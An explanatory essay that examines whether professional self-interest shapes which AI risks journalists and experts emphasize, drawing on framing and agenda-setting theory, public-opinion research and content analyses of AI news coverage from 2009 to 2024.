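# How professional self-interest shapes which AI risks journalists and experts emphasize

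## What the claim says and how it can be tested

The claim is that professional self-interest helps determine which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) the public hears about. Professional self-interest is what a person or organization stands to gain or lose, through their work, from how people present an AI risk. Most people learn about these risks from journalists and from the researchers, executives and critics whom journalists quote, many of whom work in fields that AI is changing. A reporter may lose work to AI, an AI laboratory's chief executive sells it, and an academic's next grant may depend on how urgent the subject looks.

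The New York Times is one example. In December 2023 it sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft over the use of Times articles to train AI models, and its reporters went on covering both companies. In 2025 it also licensed its work to Amazon, one of many deals between publishers and AI firms in the reference list of *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026). Such deals are now common in the news business. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies as of April 2026, and a reported value of $250 million or more for OpenAI's deal with News Corp, owner of The Wall Street Journal. Someone who reads a long Times article about AI and copyright can fairly wonder whether the editors would have given it the same space without the lawsuit, but can't tell from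 the article itself.

The modest version of the claim is that journalists and experts emphasize the real risks that affect them. The strong version is that they exaggerate risks, or play them down, because doing so benefits them. Evidence of selective emphasis is much easier to find than evidence of exaggeration, and people often confuse the two.

### The risks and the stakes

Arguments about AI coverage mostly concern three risks. Occupational threat is the risk that AI takes people's work or lowers its value. Copyright complaints largely belong here, because the complaint is that AI companies took work without paying for it. Misuse is harm that people do with AI on purpose, such as fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks or weapons. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death, including human extinction, or lasting loss of human control.

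Critics of the attention given to catastrophe usually want more attention for present harms, meaning damage that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and wrongful decisions. Present harms can overlap with misuse, as when someone commits fraud with a cloned voice, but they also include harms that nobody intended, such as a wrongful arrest after a face-recognition error.

The stakes divide into four kinds, and each would favor a different emphasis if the claim is right.

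| Stake | What it consists of | Emphasis it would favor |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational interest | A worker's stake in keeping a job, its pay and its standing | Lost jobs, errors in AI output |
| Employer's interest | The stake of the company that owns a newsroom or laboratory, such as a lawsuit, a licensing deal or a product | Copyright wrongs if the company sues, fewer of them if it licenses |
| Funder's interest | The aims of whoever pays for reporting or research from outside | Whichever risk the funder cares about |
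| Career interest | A stake in the attention, grants and authority that come when one's own subject looks urgent | One's own subject |

One person can have several of these interests at once, and they can conflict. A publisher may hope to save money with the same tools that its reporters fear. Fast Company Middle East's *AI is painful for journalists but healthy for journalism* likens the reporters' view of AI to a farmer's view of an invasive species. A survey by the Reuters Institute, a center for the study of journalism at Oxford, found that 62% of UK journalists see AI as a large or very large threat to journalism, while 15% see it as a large or very large opportunity.

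The charge about funders comes up most often over catastrophic risk. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that reporters quote warnings of extinction without mentioning who funds the organizations behind them, and names the wealthy donors Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. It argues that reporters should ask who is issuing each warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds the work. Those are good questions, and they apply to critics too. The Freethink article is an extract from its writer's forthcoming book on the subject, which gives the writer a career interest in the sense above.

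### How emphasis has effects

The risks that journalists and experts stress matter because emphasis frames an issue, suggesting what the problem is and what to do about it. Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that people can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgment and propose a remedy. As an example, he cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of the subjects told that a program would save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble, compared with 22% of those told that 400 would die under the same program. Similarly, a story about a bank fraud that used a cloned voice could accurately focus on the criminals, on the company that released the voice tool without safeguards, or on how fast AI is advancing, and each focus would suggest a different law.

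Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the idea in 1972 with a study of voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters' list of the main issues closely matched the previous month's news. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs later counted more than 300 studies of the effect. Most comparisons of the media's ranking of issues with the public's gave correlations of +0.50 or better, where 1 would be a perfect match. These correlations don't show whether the public follows the media or the media follow the public, but laboratory experiments and repeated interviews with the same voters suggest that coverage influences the public.

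The effect also varies with the audience. The correlation with television's agenda was +0.05 among people who felt little need for guidance on an election and +0.55 among those who found the election both relevant and confusing. AI seems confusing to most people, so one would expect coverage to influence them more than usual. McCombs adds that a media agenda results from countless daily decisions by journalists and their supervisors, with no master plan. Self-interest could shape those small decisions without anyone intending it.

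Experts have a further reason to care about definitions. The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in his 1988 book *The System of Professions* that professions compete for jurisdiction, the recognized right to handle a certain kind of problem. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) gives the example of psychiatrists and social workers, who fought over the right to treat mentally ill patients. Abbott argued that professions differ from other trades in having abstract knowledge, which they can use to redefine a problem as their own, as medicine did with alcoholism and obesity. If the main danger of AI is loss of control, the people to consult are computer scientists who study it. If the danger is discrimination, lawyers and social scientists have the better claim, and if it is cyberattack, security specialists do. A later review that shares the book's title, *The system of professions*,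 concludes that the theory can predict where professions will clash but not who will win.

### How strongly self-interest shapes opinion

Political psychologists have found for decades that people's views on public policy follow their interests less closely than it may seem. David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed the survey evidence around 1990 and concluded that self-interest usually predicts policy opinions only weakly. The main exceptions were cases where the stakes were large and clear, such as a cut in one's own property tax. Long-standing loyalties such as party and ideology, which researchers call symbolic attitudes, predicted opinions much better. *Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy* (2009) re-examined the question using US election surveys from 1972 to 2004 and found that symbolic attitudes were still much better predictors of opinions on guaranteed jobs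 and national health insurance.

Weeden and Kurzban (2017), in *Self‐Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*, argue that earlier scholars missed the effect of self-interest because they defined it narrowly, refused to interpret demographic differences, and treated the interest of one's group as separate from one's own. In ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest*, they compare unemployed Americans with full-time workers. About three quarters of the unemployed think the government should provide a decent standard of living for people without work, compared with fewer than half of full-time workers. Over half of the unemployed want more spending on unemployment benefits, compared with around a quarter of full-time workers. Much of the dispute is about what counts as self-interest. A reporter's fear of what AI will do to journalism as a whole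 is a group interest, which Weeden and Kurzban would include and a stricter definition would leave out.

The older finding suggests that tests of journalists and experts should focus on cases where the stake is large, clear and personal, such as the possible loss of their own jobs. An employer's lawsuit mostly doesn't meet that standard, since a reporter gains little if the publisher wins, and any effect would have to pass through editors or through a sense of what the company would like. The surveys also measured what people support, which can differ from what journalists publish, because their work goes through editors and professional rules first.

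AI coverage may differ greatly from what journalists' self-interest would predict. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* argues that much of the reporting is too credulous, though many technologists complain that it is relentlessly negative. If the Reuters Institute piece is right, journalists have produced a lot of flattering coverage of a technology that most of them see as a threat.

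### Other explanations

Self-interest has several rivals, and most of them predict the same headlines.

Readers click on bad news. According to Freethink, Steve Rose of The Guardian reported that his article on worst-case AI scenarios drew five times as many readers as the one on best cases. An outlet could run extinction stories for that reason alone, without having any view about AI. But every outlet has this commercial interest in every subject, so it can't explain why two outlets cover AI differently.

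Reporters also depend on the people who will talk to them. Entman's example is the debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when American political leaders disagreed about whether to fight at once or give sanctions more time. Hardly any of them argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so the option barely appeared in the news. He thought journalists often let the most skillful media manipulators impose their frames. AI companies have press offices and safety organizations have articulate spokespeople, but a translator who has lost half her clients has neither.

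Political leanings can also shape coverage. An outlet that distrusts large companies will find plenty to dislike in the AI industry whether or not it has a lawsuit, and one that distrusts regulation will be less receptive to calls for new rules. National mood may have a similar effect. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which compares AI news across world regions, found that North American stories lean toward cautionary lessons and linked this regional difference to the general sentiment of each region's coverage.

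Finally, AI risks may get heavy coverage simply because they are large. The journalist Karen Hao told Freethink that AI attracts more extreme sentiment than social media did because its implications are more extreme. Honest reporters would cover a real danger heavily, so any test that ignores this possibility will count honest reporting as bias.

### What a motive does and doesn't show

Coal miners who want better ventilation have an interest in saying that the air is bad, and testing the air shows whether they are right. Likewise, whether a warning about AI is true depends on the evidence, not on whether it would benefit the person who gives it.

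A speaker's motive affects how far a warning should move a listener who can't check the evidence. In an invented example, a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. One expert profits from alarm and would issue a warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger existed, so that warning should leave the listener's estimate at 10%. A second expert loses by speaking up and would warn 50% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it weren't, so that warning should raise the estimate to about 53%. In practice, it is hard to know which kind of expert is speaking. An AI company's chief executive who warns of catastrophe may be frightening away customers, or may be advertising the product's power and inviting rules that suit the company.

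People with a stake in a risk often know more about it. An illustrator whose style turns up in AI-generated images may notice a problem that a neutral observer would miss. But knowledge doesn't always increase alarm. In the Reuters Institute's survey, senior journalists, regular users of AI and those who knew more about it were all more likely than average to see it as an opportunity. Familiarity may correct exaggerated fear. It could just as easily be that people who are comfortable with AI, or whose jobs are safe, are more likely to take it up.

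### Comparing people with different stakes

The most useful test is to compare what people with different professional stakes emphasize about the same events. Readers' appetite for bad news and the true size of the risk are then roughly the same for everyone, so any remaining difference in emphasis may come from those stakes.

In an invented example, two newspapers each devote 20% of their AI coverage to copyright. One then sues an AI company, and its share rises to 32%. The other signs a licensing deal, and its share rises to 24%, perhaps because the courts are busy with copyright cases that year. The lawsuit therefore may not explain all of the first newspaper's 12-point rise. Subtracting the second newspaper's 4-point rise leaves a gap of 8 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

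The 8-point difference could still mislead, because it doesn't show how much comes from the lawsuit and how much from the deal. Suppose a third newspaper, with neither a lawsuit nor a deal, went from 20% to 28% over the same period. The lawsuit would then have raised one newspaper's share by 4 points, and the deal would have lowered the other's by 4. The share of AI stories that are about copyright can also rise because a newspaper publishes fewer AI stories overall. A newspaper that ran 40 copyright stories out of 200 on AI, and later 40 out of 125, would go from 20% to 32% without publishing any more copyright stories.

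With 100 stories from each newspaper in each period, random variation in the gap is about 8.5 points, so a gap of 8 points is very weak evidence. With 1,000 stories in each group, the variation falls to about 2.7 points, and a gap of 8 starts to be informative. The comparison would still cover only two newspapers, and any other change at one of them, such as a new technology editor, would look like an effect of the lawsuit.

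A newspaper that already cared about copyright is more likely both to sue and to keep writing about the issue, so that existing concern could explain both. Checking earlier years helps. If the share of coverage about copyright was already rising faster at the newspaper that later sued, the lawsuit is a poor explanation. A lawsuit also produces filings and hearings that any outlet would cover, so a careful study would count stories twice, with and without those about the newspaper's own case.

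Content analysis, which counts topics, sources or tones in a body of texts by fixed rules, also has weaknesses. It treats a front-page investigation and a paragraph on page 20 as equals unless the rules say otherwise. Entman objected to this practice of adding up positive and negative statements without asking which ones readers would notice. Researchers now often use language models to sort the texts, as *The Many Morals of AI* did. The paper lists as a limitation that its results depend on how the models interpret stories. It also cautions that observational comparisons like its own do not establish causes.

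The claim is harder to test on experts than on newspapers, because experts' professional stakes rarely change on a known date. A researcher who fears human extinction will look for work on preventing it, and one who is angry about biased policing software will look for work on that. By the time anyone surveys them, each has a career interest in the risk they talk about most, but the belief may well have come before the career. Better evidence comes from experts whose stakes do change, for instance when they leave a company or lose a funder, provided that someone recorded what they said before the change.

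## What AI coverage has emphasized and whom it has quoted since 2015

Comparing outlets with different stakes in AI requires a record of what they published, and communication researchers began compiling one in the mid-2010s, as AI became regular news. Their counts mostly show that coverage before ChatGPT was more favorable than hostile, and that much of what readers heard came from people who work for companies. The record on particular risks is much weaker, because researchers designed their categories for other purposes and seldom counted job losses or human extinction separately from related subjects.

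### A business story, to 2020

In 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published an early long-term analysis of AI coverage, spanning thirty years of The New York Times. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, summarize the coverage it examined as optimistic overall, with growing concern about AI's harms in the later years.

To get a wider sample, Chuan and colleagues searched USA Today, The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Post and The Washington Post for the phrase "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to September 2018. They found 2,485 articles and sampled 399 in proportion to the number each paper published each year. The New York Times had published 1,475 of the articles found, so most of the sample still comes from one newspaper. Three graduate students read the sampled articles and recorded their topics, sources,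 and any risks or benefits.

Business and the economy was the main topic of about 35% of the articles and came up in 66%. About 65% of the articles cited at least one person from a company, 29% cited a scientist and 24% an expert from outside science. Benefits appeared in 53% of articles and risks in 48%, but the balance between them depended heavily on the subject. Of the 143 articles mainly about business, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 only risks, and about two thirds mentioned no risk.

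Coverage grew more negative toward the end of the period, and the share of articles that mentioned ethics rose from 8% in 2017 to 27% in 2018. The risks reporters raised most often were AI's technical shortcomings, lost jobs and invasions of privacy. The students also scored how specifically each article described a risk or benefit. On average, lost jobs, misuse, privacy, ethical problems and shortcomings all scored higher than any benefit, while threats to human existence scored low. Reporters in 2018 could write about laid-off workers and leaked databases, but no machine had escaped human control.

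In *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022) searched the Times and the Post back to 1985 for "automation" as well as "artificial intelligence". They sorted 10,089 articles into ten topics with a statistical method that groups texts by shared words, then read 1,039 of them to see how each presented the technology. Work was the most prominent topic. It peaked in 2016 at 383 articles, many about employees losing jobs to software, and then declined. Including "automation" in the search probably raised the share of stories about work, since the word originated in manufacturing.

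Cools and colleagues judged the coverage more optimistic than pessimistic over the whole period. The most common frames they found presented AI as a helping hand, as a technology that falls short, and as a source of conflict. They define the darkest of their ten frames, "Frankenstein monster", as a crucial threat to humankind, but their example is a machine that takes over jobs, and they found the frame especially often in stories about work. This kind of research can easily conflate threats to jobs with catastrophe, and a count of "dystopian" articles based on that definition is a poor measure of how often the two newspapers discussed extinction.

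Reporters' concern for their own jobs is a poor explanation for the 2016 peak. Software at the time could write little more than formulaic reports on company earnings or baseball games, so the jobs in these stories mostly belonged to people in other occupations. Reporters may have sympathized with those workers because they had seen layoffs at newspapers, which had been cutting staff for years as their advertising moved online.

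J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute found in 2018 that nearly 60% of British news articles on AI centered on an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the distinct sources, almost twice as many as universities. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who worked on the study and later directed the institute, gives these figures in *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (Nieman Lab, 2024), reprinted from the Reuters Institute. He also cites a Canadian report, which found that technology news tended to be optimistic, that outlets covered AI more as business than as science, and that very few critical voices appeared in the established media. A review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 published studies, which he cites as well, found that coverage was largely positive and framed AI in economic terms.

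Nielsen concedes that some reporters do write about killer robots, but such stories do not dominate, and the early counts bear this out.

 

Coverage in these years most clearly reflects the companies' own interests, and it could do so without reporters acting out of self-interest. A product launch comes with a date, a press release and an executive who is free to talk, while a story about harm can take weeks to establish.

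### The quiet years before ChatGPT

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted articles about AI in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. The number rose from about 2016, peaked in 2019, fell, and rose sharply in 2023 after the launch of ChatGPT. Two of the most careful studies of who speaks in AI news cover the dip between 2019 and 2023, so they describe the press before chatbots obviously competed with people who write for a living.

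Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, studied one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of four countries: the US, the UK, Germany and Switzerland. Their sample runs from November 2020 to November 17, 2022, thirteen days before ChatGPT was released. Eleven coders recorded who offered each interpretation of AI in 1,588 articles. Journalists offered 62.6% of the interpretations in their own voice. Businesspeople offered 13.4%, scientists 11.5%, experts from outside science 6.3% and politicians 3.2%, while interest groups and ordinary citizens offered very few. Businesspeople offered about 36% of the interpretations that did not come from journalists, and scientists about 31%.

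Zai and colleagues also used software to identify the speakers, and the ranking changed. Politicians came first with 32.8%, and journalists fell to 14.6%. The software looked for names that were the subjects of sentences, so it could count a president as a speaker in a story that only described what the president did. It also missed most reporters, who rarely name themselves in their own articles. The hand count is better evidence, and the difference between the two counts is a reason for caution about any large automated count of who is quoted.

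If journalists do most of the interpreting, their own interests could affect coverage even when they choose sources fairly. Their coverage in these two years, though, showed little alarm. Progress was the most common frame in the hand count, at 35.5%, and most of it was favorable. Ethics was the least common. The most critical speakers came from civil society, in which Zai and colleagues included interest groups, citizens and experts from outside science. Politicians and businesspeople were the most enthusiastic.

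Vicsek and colleagues closely read 208 articles published in the year to June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46% and drawbacks in 37%. Few articles made grand promises about AI, and more described it as a disappointment. Over half of the 208 mentioned its technical shortcomings. Only five raised the fear of mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

They also checked whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. They counted both company staff and university researchers developing the product as having a stake, since a researcher may be hoping for funding or be attached to the work.

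| Whom the article quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only people without such a stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The pattern is strong and fits the idea that interested sources produce favorable news. But part of the difference comes from the kind of story, because a reporter usually has the story before the sources. Someone writing up a new product calls the people who made it, and someone investigating a wrongful arrest calls the lawyer. In about a fifth of the articles that quoted only invested people, costs still dominated because the journalists added their own criticism. The share was 38% at the Times and 7% at the Journal.

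The three newspapers differed a good deal in tone. Benefits dominated in 58% of the Journal's articles, 38% of the Times's and 29% of the Post's. The 20-point gap between the Journal and the Times existed before the Journal's owner made its deal with OpenAI and before the Times's lawsuit, so those events alone could not explain a friendlier tone at the Journal today. The Post was the most critical of the three, although its owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, one of the largest sellers of AI services. This is at most suggestive evidence against the idea that owners' interests set the tone, because the sample includes only 48 Post articles from a single year.

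### Which risks made the news after ChatGPT

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, counted risks in English-language articles from the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They started with 178,172 links to recognized news sites but could download only 31,252 articles. The rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages, so the sample leans toward free news.

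OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then picked out the 12,385 articles that reported at least one negative effect of AI and summarized each effect in a sentence, producing 36,793 summaries. It sorted these into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier classifications. On 300 summaries that the researchers had sorted by hand, the model scored 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

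About 40% of the downloaded articles reported some harm, and the percentages here are shares of those articles only. Among the 7,983 of these articles from US outlets, 37.3% reported socioeconomic and environmental risks, 31.1% reported malicious actors and misuse, and 20.0% reported failures and limitations of AI systems. The share for discrimination and toxic content was about the same as for system failures, and the share for misinformation was slightly lower. An article reported about three harms on average and could count in several categories, so the seven US shares add up to roughly 152%.

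None of the three leading figures measures one of the risks that people argue about, as the repository's definitions make plain:

- **Socioeconomic and environmental risks** include lost and worsened jobs and the cheapening of creative work. They also include the concentration of power, races between AI developers, weak regulation and the energy that data centers use. A story about a data center's electricity bill counts the same as one about laid-off illustrators.
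- **System safety, failures and limitations** include AI that pursues goals of its own against human wishes, and AI with capabilities that could cause mass harm. They also include software that is unreliable or hard to explain. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer and a machine that escapes human control can fall under the same heading.
- **Malicious actors and misuse** come closest to the ordinary meaning of misuse, since they cover disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons, fraud and scams. But an article about terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon would land here, though many people would call that a catastrophic risk.

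Allaham and colleagues published totals only for the seven broad categories, so the 37.3% is an upper limit, or close to one, on the share of harm stories about occupational threat. The published totals don't show how much lower the true share is.

The mixture differs by country. These are the shares for the same three categories, rounded.

| Country | Articles reporting harm | Socioeconomic and environmental | Misuse | System failures |
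|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37% | 31% | 20% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 37% | 38% | 19% |
| India | 1,255 | 29% | 35% | 15% |
| Australia | 561 | 35% | 39% | 14% |
| Israel | 266 | 25% | 35% | 21% |
| South Africa | 206 | 45% | 33% | 18% |

Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's high figure may reflect the importance of social justice there. It may also reflect the coverage of one website, the Daily Maverick, which supplied 148 of the 206 South African articles. The Jerusalem Post supplied 190 of Israel's 266. The table's figures for the smaller countries therefore reflect the coverage of a few newsrooms more than national differences.

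### Political leaning as a rival explanation

Allaham and colleagues also grouped the US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of the harm stories from right-leaning outlets, the highest share of any group, and socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 25.7%, the lowest. For left-leaning outlets, the shares were 36.2% and 36.7%.

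Left- and right-leaning outlets also covered quite different stories within the same category. Right-leaning outlets accused the government of using AI to push a leftist agenda and complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founders as people of color. Left-leaning outlets worried that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories and reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of color. In the system failures category, left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable software, while right-leaning ones tended to write about extinction and loss of control.

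Reporters at all these outlets have broadly similar reasons to fear for their jobs, so job fears can't explain why their emphasis differs. Politics explains it better, which fits the older survey finding that party and ideology usually predict opinions better than self-interest does. But only about 460 articles came from right-leaning outlets, most of them from commentary sites such as Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller, so this sample is a poor guide to conservative newspapers.

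Readership also affects which topics outlets cover. Outlets rated right of center had the highest share of socioeconomic stories, 40.2%, but Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business supplied more than nine tenths of that group's articles, and business publications cover labor markets whatever their politics.

Allaham and colleagues cite Brennen's finding that right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. But Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins later found no strong polarization in British headlines.

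### How much of the coverage was about extinction

An earlier study by the same team, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), comes closer to separating the risks. It covered the same months in 27 countries and found 16,312 articles that reported harm. The team used a different classification, adding their own categories where the existing one had gaps. Economic risks appeared in about 25.3% of the articles and existential risks in 7.24%.

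Those figures amount to roughly 10% and just under 3% of all 42,853 articles the team downloaded. The economic category still mixes the labor market with financial instability and trading. The existential category is much closer to the usual meaning of catastrophic risk, since it covers human extinction, loss of control, and AI whose aims conflict with human interests.

The figure for existential risk is probably a little high. In a test on 1,060 summaries that two of the researchers had sorted by hand, the model identified 95% of those about existential risk, but a quarter of the summaries it labeled existential belonged in other categories. Correcting for both errors would lower the share to about 6%. The team's published instructions also define existential threats as unequal access to AI, in nearly the same words as the ethics category. That looks like a copying mistake, and the test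 results suggest that the model mostly went by the category's name anyway.

Compared with the 20% for system failures in US outlets, these figures suggest that perhaps a third of the stories in that category concerned catastrophe and the rest ordinary malfunction. The comparison is rough because the two studies sorted harms differently. It still undercuts the complaint that extinction crowded out other risks, at least in the number of articles, but neither study weighted articles by prominence.

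Existential risk was somewhat more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%). It was also more common in Europe and the Middle East (about 9% in each) than in North America (6.7%).

Of the 1,060 hand-sorted summaries, only 5 concerned AI's effect on the independence or reliability of journalism, compared with 140 on economic harm and 38 on existential risk. If the press had used AI coverage mainly to defend itself, there should have been more than five. But the team's categories would have placed a story about reporters losing their jobs under economic harm, and one about copyright under fundamental rights. The press certainly covered its own troubles more than the count of five suggests, but how much more can't be measured from these categories.

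Emphasis also differed between English and Spanish coverage. Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, compared 836 English news articles with 826 Spanish ones, published between 2019 and 2024. The English articles came from Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, and the Spanish ones from Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Spain. Corporate investment and market competition featured heavily in English and had no direct counterpart in Spanish. Automation, displaced workers and labor conflict were more prominent in Spanish. Comparisons of AI with humans, including warnings of extinction, were about equally prominent in both.

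Paganoni and Becerra point to differences in labor markets and to the biggest technology companies being headquartered in the global North. Reporters in Buenos Aires and New York face much the same software, so national circumstances are a more natural explanation for this contrast than journalists' fear for their own work. However, the two sets of articles were gathered differently. For the Spanish articles, the researchers relied on the newspapers' own search engines, which favored recent stories, and those were more likely to be about ChatGPT.

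### Whose voices and concerns dominate

Only one study here counts journalists' sources after ChatGPT's release, and it is small. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Civil society organizations accounted for 3.5% of the people mentioned. Barakat also noticed that the Times tended to call industry insiders "experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

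The Times's lawsuit began just before this period, and industry still supplied two thirds of the people the paper quoted. Without a matching count from before the lawsuit, there is no way to know whether that share had changed. Quoting people also doesn't imply agreeing with them. Barakat's sample includes a report on a court's dismissal of a suit by X, the social media company, which nobody could cover without including the company. Barakat also has a stake, as a researcher at The Maybe, a public interest firm whose team invites readers to get in touch about diversifying the sources that the media cite.

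The figures for industry's share of voices range widely because researchers counted different things.

| Study | Coverage | What the researchers counted | Industry or business share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues, as Nielsen reports | UK, 2018 | Distinct sources | 33% |
| Chuan and colleagues | Five US newspapers, 2009 to 2018 | Articles citing at least one such source | 65% |
| Zai and colleagues | Eight newspapers in four countries, 2020 to 2022 | Interpretations of AI, including journalists' own | 13% |
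| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers, 2021 to 2022 | Articles citing at least one such source | 75% |
| Barakat | The New York Times, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% |

This table doesn't establish a rising trend, because only the figures from Chuan and from Vicsek count the same thing, and their samples share just two newspapers. Still, in every study business was the largest group of outside voices or close to it, and activists were scarce. Vicsek and colleagues found an activist in only 8 of 208 articles, and 7 of those 8 focused mostly on costs.

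Coverage has therefore focused mainly on companies' concerns: what AI can do, who is investing in it, and who is ahead. When outlets reported harm, they wrote most about economic and social damage and people misusing AI, and little about extinction. If journalists' occupational interest shaped coverage, most of the counts should have found more hostility to AI than they did. That explanation might fit the period since ChatGPT's launch better, but no study here used a single method to track job-loss stories from before the launch to after it. The counts also end by October 2024, well before the extinction headlines of September 2026.

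None of these studies measures self-interest. Vicsek and colleagues came closest by recording which sources had a stake in a product. No team recorded whether reporters had such a stake, whether their jobs were at risk, whether their publishers were suing an AI company or selling to one, or who had paid for the reporting.

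## Journalists reporting on AI in their own trade

Journalists are a good group for testing whether professional self-interest shapes coverage of AI, because they know AI can already do part of their work and they write the news about it. If self-interest does shape coverage, stories about AI should be more negative when they concern writing and the media than when they concern other fields. Writers should also get more attention than other workers whose jobs are just as exposed. Some evidence supports the first prediction, but nobody seems to have measured whether writers get more attention.

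### What journalists think they stand to lose

The best evidence on journalists' own stake in AI is the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, an online survey of 1,004 journalists that ran from August 29 to November 4, 2024. Its sample came from a commercial database of journalists and is broadly representative of the profession in the UK. The main result was that 62% saw AI as at least a large threat to journalism, 15% saw it as at least a large opportunity, and 5% saw it as both.

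The question was about journalism, though, and reporters can worry about their profession without worrying about their own income. Many of the worries were about standards, with 60% extremely concerned about public trust in journalism, 57% about accuracy and 54% about originality.

Newer surveys use less careful sampling but include more direct questions about jobs. In a 2026 survey by Muck Rack, which sells software to publicists, 66% of journalists felt their jobs were secure for the next 12 months, according to MediaPost's *Journalists Sound Off*. Magazine Manager's *Tool Of The Trade* reports that, in the same survey, concern about unchecked AI rose from 18% to 26% in a year, but lack of funding and disinformation each worried more journalists. In Medianet's *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals*, 22% of 803 journalists in Australia reported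 AI-related job losses during 2025, which could mean their own jobs or their colleagues'.

Journalists have a stake in how AI affects their trade, but most have worried more about the trade's future than about their own next paycheck, and a direct personal stake usually influences opinions more.

People outside journalism hold similar views without the same stake. Pew Research Center's *Americans largely foresee AI having negative effects on news, journalists* found that 59% of Americans expect AI to mean fewer jobs for journalists over the next two decades. In *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey that included British and American workers, 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Newspaper subscribers are disproportionately white-collar, so an editor who runs many stories about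 AI threatening professional jobs may simply be covering what matters to readers.

In the Reuters Institute survey, 43% of business reporters used AI for work at least weekly, compared with 21% of lifestyle reporters. Daily users of AI were about evenly split, with 48% seeing a large threat and 45% a large opportunity. Business has been the main subject of AI news for years, so the reporters who write much of it may be among the journalists least hostile to AI. That could partly explain why a worried profession has produced so much friendly coverage.

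### Whether AI news is darker when it concerns the media

*The Many Morals of AI*, by Andrew Piper and Edie Pearman of McGill University, comes closest to a test. They collected 8,924 news articles about AI, published between January 2022 and early September 2024, from twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles from the same search that were mainly about something else.

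Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then processed all 12,924 articles. For each one, they wrote the moral of the story in one sentence, reduced that to a few keywords, classified the article's tone as positive, negative or neutral, and listed the industries involved.

For the four North American newspapers (The New York Times, The Washington Post, The Wall Street Journal and Canada's Globe and Mail), Piper and Pearman compared the odds of a positive and a negative tone across the 15 most common industries. As occupational interest would predict, media and entertainment was at the negative end, along with law, while healthcare, semiconductors, retail and finance were generally positive.

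But politics was the most negative field of all, and reporters don't fear losing jobs in politics to AI. Worries about faked videos of candidates can make coverage negative even when reporters' own jobs aren't at stake. The period also includes the Hollywood writers' strike and the start of the Times's lawsuit, real conflicts that any outlet would report as such, and copyright cases may account for some of the negative coverage of law. The models could label a story with any industry, so a story about lies on social media could count as a media story too.

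A better test would check whether AI news in India and China, which is much more positive than in North America, also becomes more negative when the subject is journalism or film. If it does, American lawsuits and strikes would be a less likely explanation. Piper and Pearman report the industry comparison only for North America, but their dataset includes industry labels for every region, so someone could run this test.

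Their regional result mostly counts against the occupational explanation. After adjusting for differences between the models and the wording of the instructions, they estimate that 33.1% of North American AI stories were negative, against 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. But 40.8% of the North American comparison articles were also negative. The newspapers in New York and Toronto were more negative in general, and if anything slightly less negative about AI than about other subjects.

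Cautionary morals followed the same pattern. North American AI stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry one, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman accounted for tone. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn, so there is probably a small difference that tone doesn't explain. Reporters' fear for their jobs could be the cause, but so could many other things.

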